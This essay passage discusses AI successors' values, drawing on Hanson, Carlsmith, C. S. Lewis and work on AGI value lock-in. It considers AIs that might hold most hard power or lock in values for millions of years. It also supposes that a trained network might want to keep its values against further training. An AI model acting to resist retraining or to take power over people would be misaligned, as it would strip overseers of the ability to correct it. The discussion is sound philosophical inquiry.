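Two readers of the review disagreed about how predictable such changes are. Falk Lieder thought people could have foreseen the appeal of sucralose, because evolution equips animals with crude detectors for useful things and a new substance can trigger them. Engineers might therefore be able to predict similar failures in AI. Erich Grunewald answered that nobody could have predicted poetry, chess or monasticism. His examples support Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that wants are unpredictable. They also give Hanson some support,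 because unpredictable wants are dangerous only if many of them give a powerful creature a reason to harm others, and monks did not turn on everyone else.

### Hanson's own fear of drift

Hanson also worries a great deal about changes in human values. *My Culture Posts*, which lists his writing on the subject up to February 2025, has more than fifty entries, including "I Fear Maladaptive Culture" and "Humanity's Sports Car Has Broken Steering". It also includes "Don't Enslave Digital Minds".

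In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, Hanson argues that the world's cultures are less varied than they were centuries ago, change faster from within, and face weaker selection. His argument concerns norms and marks of status, which people have to share with those around them. One person can try a new song or tool and drop it if it is no good. A norm about marriage or work is harder to test, so a harmful one tends to disappear only when societies that hold it shrink, fail or copy their neighbours. According to *Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument*, which summarizes a talk he gave in 2024, he thinks selection has weakened because there are fewer cultures and less famine and war. He regards falling fertility as one result, and expects it to shrink the population. According to a summary of his interview on the podcast The Trajectory, he expects the present world order to collapse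 and be replaced by a more adaptive one unless it changes course radically.

Hanson seems to be telling people to accept strange descendants while warning them that their culture is going wrong. He still holds both views. In September 2026 he published "Don't Other AIs" and, four days later, "Innovation Without Feedback Is Drift".

The two views are compatible because Hanson means something different by drift. Value drift is a change in values that can't be justified by any standard the earlier people would accept, while Hanson's cultural drift is change that selection doesn't correct. The rise of farming may have been value drift, since many foragers would have hated kings and inherited rank, but it wasn't cultural drift, because farming societies outgrew the foragers. A couple might think carefully and have only one child because they have always wanted time for other things. Their values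 haven't drifted, but if most couples did the same and the society dwindled, Hanson would call that cultural drift. So he can accept that later people will want different things and still fear that a culture will lose the ability to sustain itself.

His preferred remedies also fit his dislike of central control. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* he hopes that people who don't want capitalism to control more of human life will let it control the world of AIs, where competition could select strongly enough to end the drift. This could fail if people hated AIs too much, or loved them so much that they protected them from capitalism.

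However, selection favours whatever lasts and spreads, and Bostrom's uninhabited society might do both. In Lantz's paraphrase, when Katja Grace asked Hanson about this, he replied that nobody can ever prove that something is conscious, and that if customers care whether their AIs have experiences, companies will supply AIs that do. He guessed that people would pay at least 5 per cent more for a conscious assistant or cook. Grace thought they might prefer one that felt nothing. If she is right, the market would favour AIs without experiences, and competition would end the drift Hanson fears by producing a result that most people fear more.

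Hanson told Grace that he would rather see a civilization spread to other stars, with values very weird by our standards, than see one control its descendants, stay at home and slowly decay. This too is a judgement by someone alive now about what later generations should be like, although it leaves them far freer than a detailed plan would.

### Disputes about facts and disputes about morals

One reader of Hanson's reply to Muehlhauser and Salamon objected that Hanson had no idea how large the space of possible minds is. People disagree with their descendants about which god to worship or whom they may kill, but no generation has wanted to convert the Earth and everyone on it into computing hardware. The dispute is mostly factual. The number of possible minds doesn't settle it, because companies don't choose among them at random. Hanson expects companies to build AIs that fit into human jobs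 and therefore have roughly human values. In "Does AI Risk 'Other' the AIs?", Carlsmith thinks Hanson moves too quickly, since a system can do a human job well without wanting what humans want.

The same reader pointed out that people don't typically have both the ability and the desire to exterminate their ancestors. Hanson expects law and social incentives to restrain AIs as they restrain people. Carlsmith doubts that these restraints would work if AIs had most of the hard power. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay defended Hanson by arguing that AIs need not act as one bloc, just as clever people could in principle band together and defeat everyone else but have too little in common to try. Another reader answered that if most AIs were badly aligned, the outcome for humans could be much the same without any alliance. This dispute is also about facts, and the comparison with children may be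 wrong. When farmers spread across Europe, those who displaced the foragers were mostly not the foragers' children.

The person who reposted Hanson's reply argued that calling something a descendant doesn't settle the question, since someone could also call a computer virus our child. He also argued that if choosing a friendly AI design over an unfriendly one amounts to brainwashing, or unfairly denies the other AI its existence, then so does choosing the unfriendly design. Builders still create an AI's values even if they avoid finding out what those values are.

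That moral point seems to show that the builders do no special wrong by choosing an AI's values deliberately. But Hanson objects mainly to the builders stopping everybody else from choosing differently, and the point doesn't show that they may do that.

He also has a moral objection. When Grace asked whether people should try to reduce the risk that later values will be worthless, he said this was neither feasible nor fair, because our descendants should choose what they become, as we do. He compared it to people in 1960 deciding what all future computers could be like. Grace replied that people in 1960 did build the computers they wanted. He agreed, but said they had not tried to constrain all later ones.

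People often argue against limiting later generations' values by asking whether we are glad that the ancient Greeks didn't fix ours. Carlsmith points out that almost any creature would be glad that nobody had intervened to give it different values. If people carelessly created beings who wanted as much suffering as possible, those beings would be glad too. He thinks a better first test is whether the Greeks themselves would be glad on reflection. If someone could have convinced Aristotle that slavery was wrong, preventing abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards.

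In a later conversation that Lantz paraphrases, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz told Hanson that most people of the past would, on reflection, endorse most modern values. Hanson replied by listing things many of them would deplore, such as abandoning their gods, neglecting family lineages and talking back to elders. He thinks argument has rarely changed values and that people mostly go along with their surroundings. Carlsmith argues that if the Greeks would still be horrified by modern values after full reflection, and we should treat our descendants as the Greeks treated theirs, then we should allow a future that would horrify us after full reflection. He asks why that would be good.

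A Hansonian could answer that prevention would be worse, which is largely a factual claim, or that each generation deserves its turn to choose its values, which is a moral one. The moral answer is attractive because people can accept it without admiring the result. But it doesn't justify allowing every outcome. An uninhabited society has no later generations to take a turn, and people in a society with locked-in values can't use theirs. Someone who cares about fairness between generations therefore has a reason to prevent both.

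Much of the disagreement between Soares and Hanson would disappear if everyone agreed that AIs would differ from us no more than our grandchildren will, because Soares already welcomes children whose values baffle him. It would also shrink if everyone expected AIs to kill people and feel nothing, because Hanson, in Lantz's account, doesn't defend the paperclip maximizer as a good successor and dismisses it as a cartoon that no competitive environment would produce. They would still disagree about a peaceful, conscious civilization whose values we could never accept, even after every explanation.

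### Lewis's conditioners

C. S. Lewis gave the classic argument against shaping posterity in *The Abolition of Man* (1943), which Carlsmith discusses at length. Lewis argued that whenever humanity gains power over nature, some people gain power over others, and earlier generations gain power over later ones. He imagined an age, perhaps the hundredth century, when people had mastered heredity and education well enough to make their descendants whatever they pleased. The descendants might inherit wonderful machines, but their ancestors would have decided how they would use them. A few hundred people in that age, whom Lewis called the conditioners, would decide for billions.

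A vote would include more people in the decision, but still only a small fraction of those it could affect. If eight billion people at a time, each living 80 years, inhabited the Earth for another million years, about 100 trillion people would live in that time. People alive today would be about one in 12,500 of them.

Lewis's deeper complaint concerns the conditioners' motives. He believed in an objective morality, which he called the Tao and thought all the great cultures had recognized. A Roman father who sincerely taught his son that it was noble to die for Rome was passing on a standard that he also had to obey. Lewis compared him to an old bird teaching a young one to fly. If the father didn't believe this and only found patriotic sons useful, he was like a poultry-keeper raising birds for purposes they knew nothing about. The conditioners would treat everyone this way. They could not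 use their sense of duty to decide what people would value, because they would also be deciding whether people would have a sense of duty at all. Lewis thought they would have only their own impulses to guide them.

Carlsmith takes the argument seriously because he sees a resemblance between the conditioners and the programmers in Yudkowsky's account of coherent extrapolated volition. He thinks people in that position should take great care not to lose sight of objective morality, if there is one. But he objects that Lewis doesn't help anyone who concludes that there isn't. Even if we would all be tyrants without the Tao, that is no evidence that it exists. The argument would also condemn ordinary parents, because a small child may have no settled values for them to consult.

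Carlsmith also thinks Lewis confuses changing a person with affecting who will exist. Suppose a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Alice, who cares only about paperclips, and someone diverts it to a button that will create Bob, who loves joy and beauty. That person hasn't altered Alice's brain. Bob is glad to exist, and someone foreseeing his choices doesn't make him less free. If you learned that a powerful being had created you because you would have your present goals, you could still leave your job tomorrow.

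This seems a good answer to the charge that Bob is a slave, but a much weaker defence of his creator, because workers designed to love drudgery would be in Bob's position too. Carlsmith recognises this problem and gives the example of a dictator who fills the future with happy copies of himself, all loyal to the regime. He also lists other ways a creator can go wrong, such as giving new beings less than they are owed or choosing values that the creator would reject on reflection.

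Training an AI may also be more like changing Alice than creating Bob. Developers repeatedly adjust the same network rather than writing a finished mind from scratch, and at some point that network might have values and want to keep them. If the network mattered morally, further training could be a kind of brainwashing. Carlsmith thinks changing someone's values by force can still be justified in defence of others. It would be permissible, for example, to fire a dart that made a Nazi permanently kind if that were the only way to stop him from shooting five children, but not to fire it at a neighbour who quietly collects paperclips.

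Lewis's argument leaves little room for anyone to influence later values without the authority of the Tao, but somebody or something will influence them anyway. If the present generation doesn't try to, those values will depend on natural selection, accident and whoever does try. Carlsmith sees no reason to think these are always better guides, since unguided nature also produced smallpox and dementia. But he thinks civilization is nowhere near ready for that much influence, so he doesn't conclude that people should take control soon.

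### Tolerance, boundaries and shared power

In "Being Nicer than Clippy", Carlsmith suggests that people could rely less on giving their successors the right values. He separates the fear that AI might kill people, seize their property and overthrow their governments from the fear that it might gain influence and use the resources of the future for something worthless. Societies have long-established norms that forbid the behaviour in the first case and permit force in self-defence, but liberal norms give much less guidance about the second.

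He imagines a group of humans who love paperclips. They obey the law, treat everyone kindly, and keep neat stacks of paperclip boxes in their garages. A tolerant society would leave them alone, as it does stamp collectors and Mormons. He then supposes that they are also unusually productive and well organized. Through fair trade and open persuasion they grow richer and more numerous, until they are likely to control most of humanity's future. Everyone else keeps plenty of land and remains completely safe, but nearly all the distant galaxies become paperclips.

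Carlsmith thinks it would be a catastrophic waste if paperclip-lovers settled the galaxies. But he also thinks their opponents would not be justified in treating them as invaders, because the galaxies are unclaimed. The opponents could argue, work harder or settle the galaxies first. He warns that if people may coerce anyone whose values differ from theirs, they will get either constant conflict or enforced uniformity.

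Carlsmith extends this tolerance to AIs that can be wronged. If such AIs already live among us when somebody decides whose wishes will guide the future, he thinks they should plausibly have a say. Excluding them because they aren't human would be prejudice, and the argument that their values would make the future worse by our standards would also justify excluding many humans. The tolerance doesn't cover murder, slavery or a private torture chamber, and Carlsmith admits that people have to draw on human values to decide where its limits are.

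Under this approach, a founding generation doesn't have to specify everything that makes life worth living, and its successors can differ from it enormously as long as they leave one another room to live. If boundaries held in Bostrom's story, the uploads who wanted to keep their abilities would lose influence but keep their homes, and the society would never be completely uninhabited.

But respect for boundaries is also a value, and it can drift. The paperclip-lovers are harmless only because Carlsmith stipulates that they keep obeying the law once they are strong enough to ignore it. Dividing power among several groups helps, because the others can resist one that stops cooperating, but in his example that balance is gone by the end. People who rely on tolerance therefore still have to pass on at least one value, respect for boundaries, very reliably.

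### How long values could last

Hanson's rule that each generation should have its turn assumes that later generations will be able to take theirs. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that AI able to do any task as well and as cheaply as a person would make it possible to prevent that. They think an institution run by such AIs could pursue almost any chosen set of values for at least millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers set it up and gave it the means to defend itself. They claim that this is feasible, but not that it is likely.

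Governments have often wanted to last and failed. The pharaoh Akhenaten suppressed the worship of every god but one, but Egyptians gradually returned to the others after he died. Finnveden and colleagues write that such governments can fail because outsiders invade, leaders die, subjects rebel, or new technologies favour new values. A worldwide institution would have no outsiders to invade it, its AIs would not age, and loyal AIs could outnumber any rebels. Once people had invented every major technology, that source of change would disappear too.

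An institution with a 1 per cent chance of failing each century would almost certainly fail within a million years, since its chance of surviving that long would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁴⁴. For an even chance of survival, its yearly risk would have to stay below about 0.7 in a million. Keeping copies of its values makes this more plausible. Suppose ten sites each hold a complete record, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of destruction in any year. If the surviving sites replace whatever is lost, the chance that all ten fail in the same year is 10⁻²⁰. The main danger is an event that affects all the sites at once, such as a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack.

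Preserving a record is easier than preserving the motivation to follow it. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson observes that firms, cities and nations can live indefinitely but often change their values, and that software tends to rot even though it need never die. Finnveden and colleagues suggest ways an institution could guard against such changes. For an important decision, it could restart an AI from its original state, so that the AI had no chance to drift, and tell it only what it needed to know. It could have many copies judge independently and take a majority vote, which would remove random changes. It could also forbid lines of thought that tended to unsettle the original values, even if that meant ending progress in philosophy. Hanson's examples show that long-lived organizations don't stay the same by default, but they are weaker evidence about an institution that can restore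 its founders' judgement at will and is prepared to stagnate.

Finnveden and colleagues are more confident that the records would survive than that these methods would remove every source of drift. Like Hanson, they think contact with powerful aliens could end even a very stable regime. Hanson expects such contact in roughly a billion years.

Nobody would have to decide on permanence at the start. If AI compressed centuries of upheaval into a few years, leaders might want a very stable order to survive their own lifetimes, and once the inspections and enforcement were in place, extending it might take little more effort. Finnveden and colleagues do not think stability is always bad, since people might want to make human rights permanent or protect the conditions in which later people can deliberate. The possibility of lasting stability makes value totalitarianism more practical than Hanson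 thought in 2012, and therefore more frightening. It also makes leaving later generations alone less safe, since a group willing to fix their values could do so for all of them.

### Who would enforce a narrow ban

A ban on only the worst departures seems to avoid the charge of value totalitarianism. It would let people change their religion, politics, families and tastes, and forbid only a few outcomes, such as a world without conscious beings. William MacAskill calls a similar idea the "lock-in paradox", in which people must lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. He wants a world that allows experiments and persuasion, but he also suggests international rules to stop any one country from becoming too populous.

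Hanson answers that a body strong enough to restrain nations in this way could itself take over and freeze values. He agrees that competition might eventually make values converge, but guesses they would converge much faster if central powers regulated competition. He also suspects that many people like such regulation because they think they already know the best values and fear those values would lose.

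Part of this objection still applies to a narrow ban, because the power needed to enforce a rule depends more on how much damage a single violation does than on how many things the rule forbids. A country that forbids murder can survive some murders, but it could not survive one machine that killed everybody. Suppose 1,000 groups could build such a machine and each had a 0.1 per cent chance of doing so in a given year. The chance that at least one succeeded would be about 63 per cent. To reduce it to 1 per cent, an enforcer would have to hold each group's chance to about one in 100,000, which would probably require inspecting all of them closely.

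Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a dominant institution might need only enough surveillance to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power, or leaving to settle space. The enforcer of a narrow ban would be tempted to seek all of these powers, because a rival could shelter people building the forbidden machine and settlers could build it somewhere else.

But the enforcer would have to watch computer chips and laboratories. It would not need to control what parents teach, what people worship or how they vote. A narrow ban therefore avoids Hanson's complaint about controlling everything related to values, but not his complaint about concentrated power. How serious that second complaint is depends on the size of the danger. Suppose a ruinous departure counts as a loss of 100 points and a tyrannical enforcer as a loss of 50, and that any enforcer has a 5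 per cent chance of becoming tyrannical. If the enforcer reduces the chance of ruin from 10 per cent to 2, the expected loss falls from 10 points to 4.5. If it reduces the chance of ruin from 3 per cent to 1, the expected loss rises from 3 points to 3.5. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree about how likely ruin is without an enforcer, so they could reach opposite conclusions even if they agreed on everything else in this calculation.

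Preventing slow departures, such as breeding out boredom, takes much less force. One community's mistake need not ruin the others, so several independent authorities could enforce the rule, even if imperfectly. A worldwide enforcer would be hard to justify for such departures.

The reason for the ban also matters. Most people in any generation would accept a rule against killing them, so an earlier generation that enforces one is hardly imposing its own tastes. A rule against creating people who can never question their values also protects the freedom of later generations. But a ban on a peaceful, voluntary slide into experience machines would override the wishes of the people it applied to. Its supporters would have to say they know better than those people what makes life worth living, a claim Lewis and Hanson distrust.

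The enforcer's values could also drift. Officials appointed to prevent a few disasters might, three centuries later, be suppressing heresy. If the founders made the enforcer unable to change, they would lock in their own judgement of what counts as a disaster, including any mistakes. Finnveden and colleagues suggest institutions that resist all changes except those made in a few ways that people endorse, such as voting and moral reflection. An essay from Forethought suggests handing decisions to AIs that consider moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities in response. Under either arrangement, the decision-makers could correct the founders' mistakes, but they could also repeal the ban. Voters whose values had drifted far enough might repeal it sincerely, after a fair debate, just when the founders would most have wanted it to hold.
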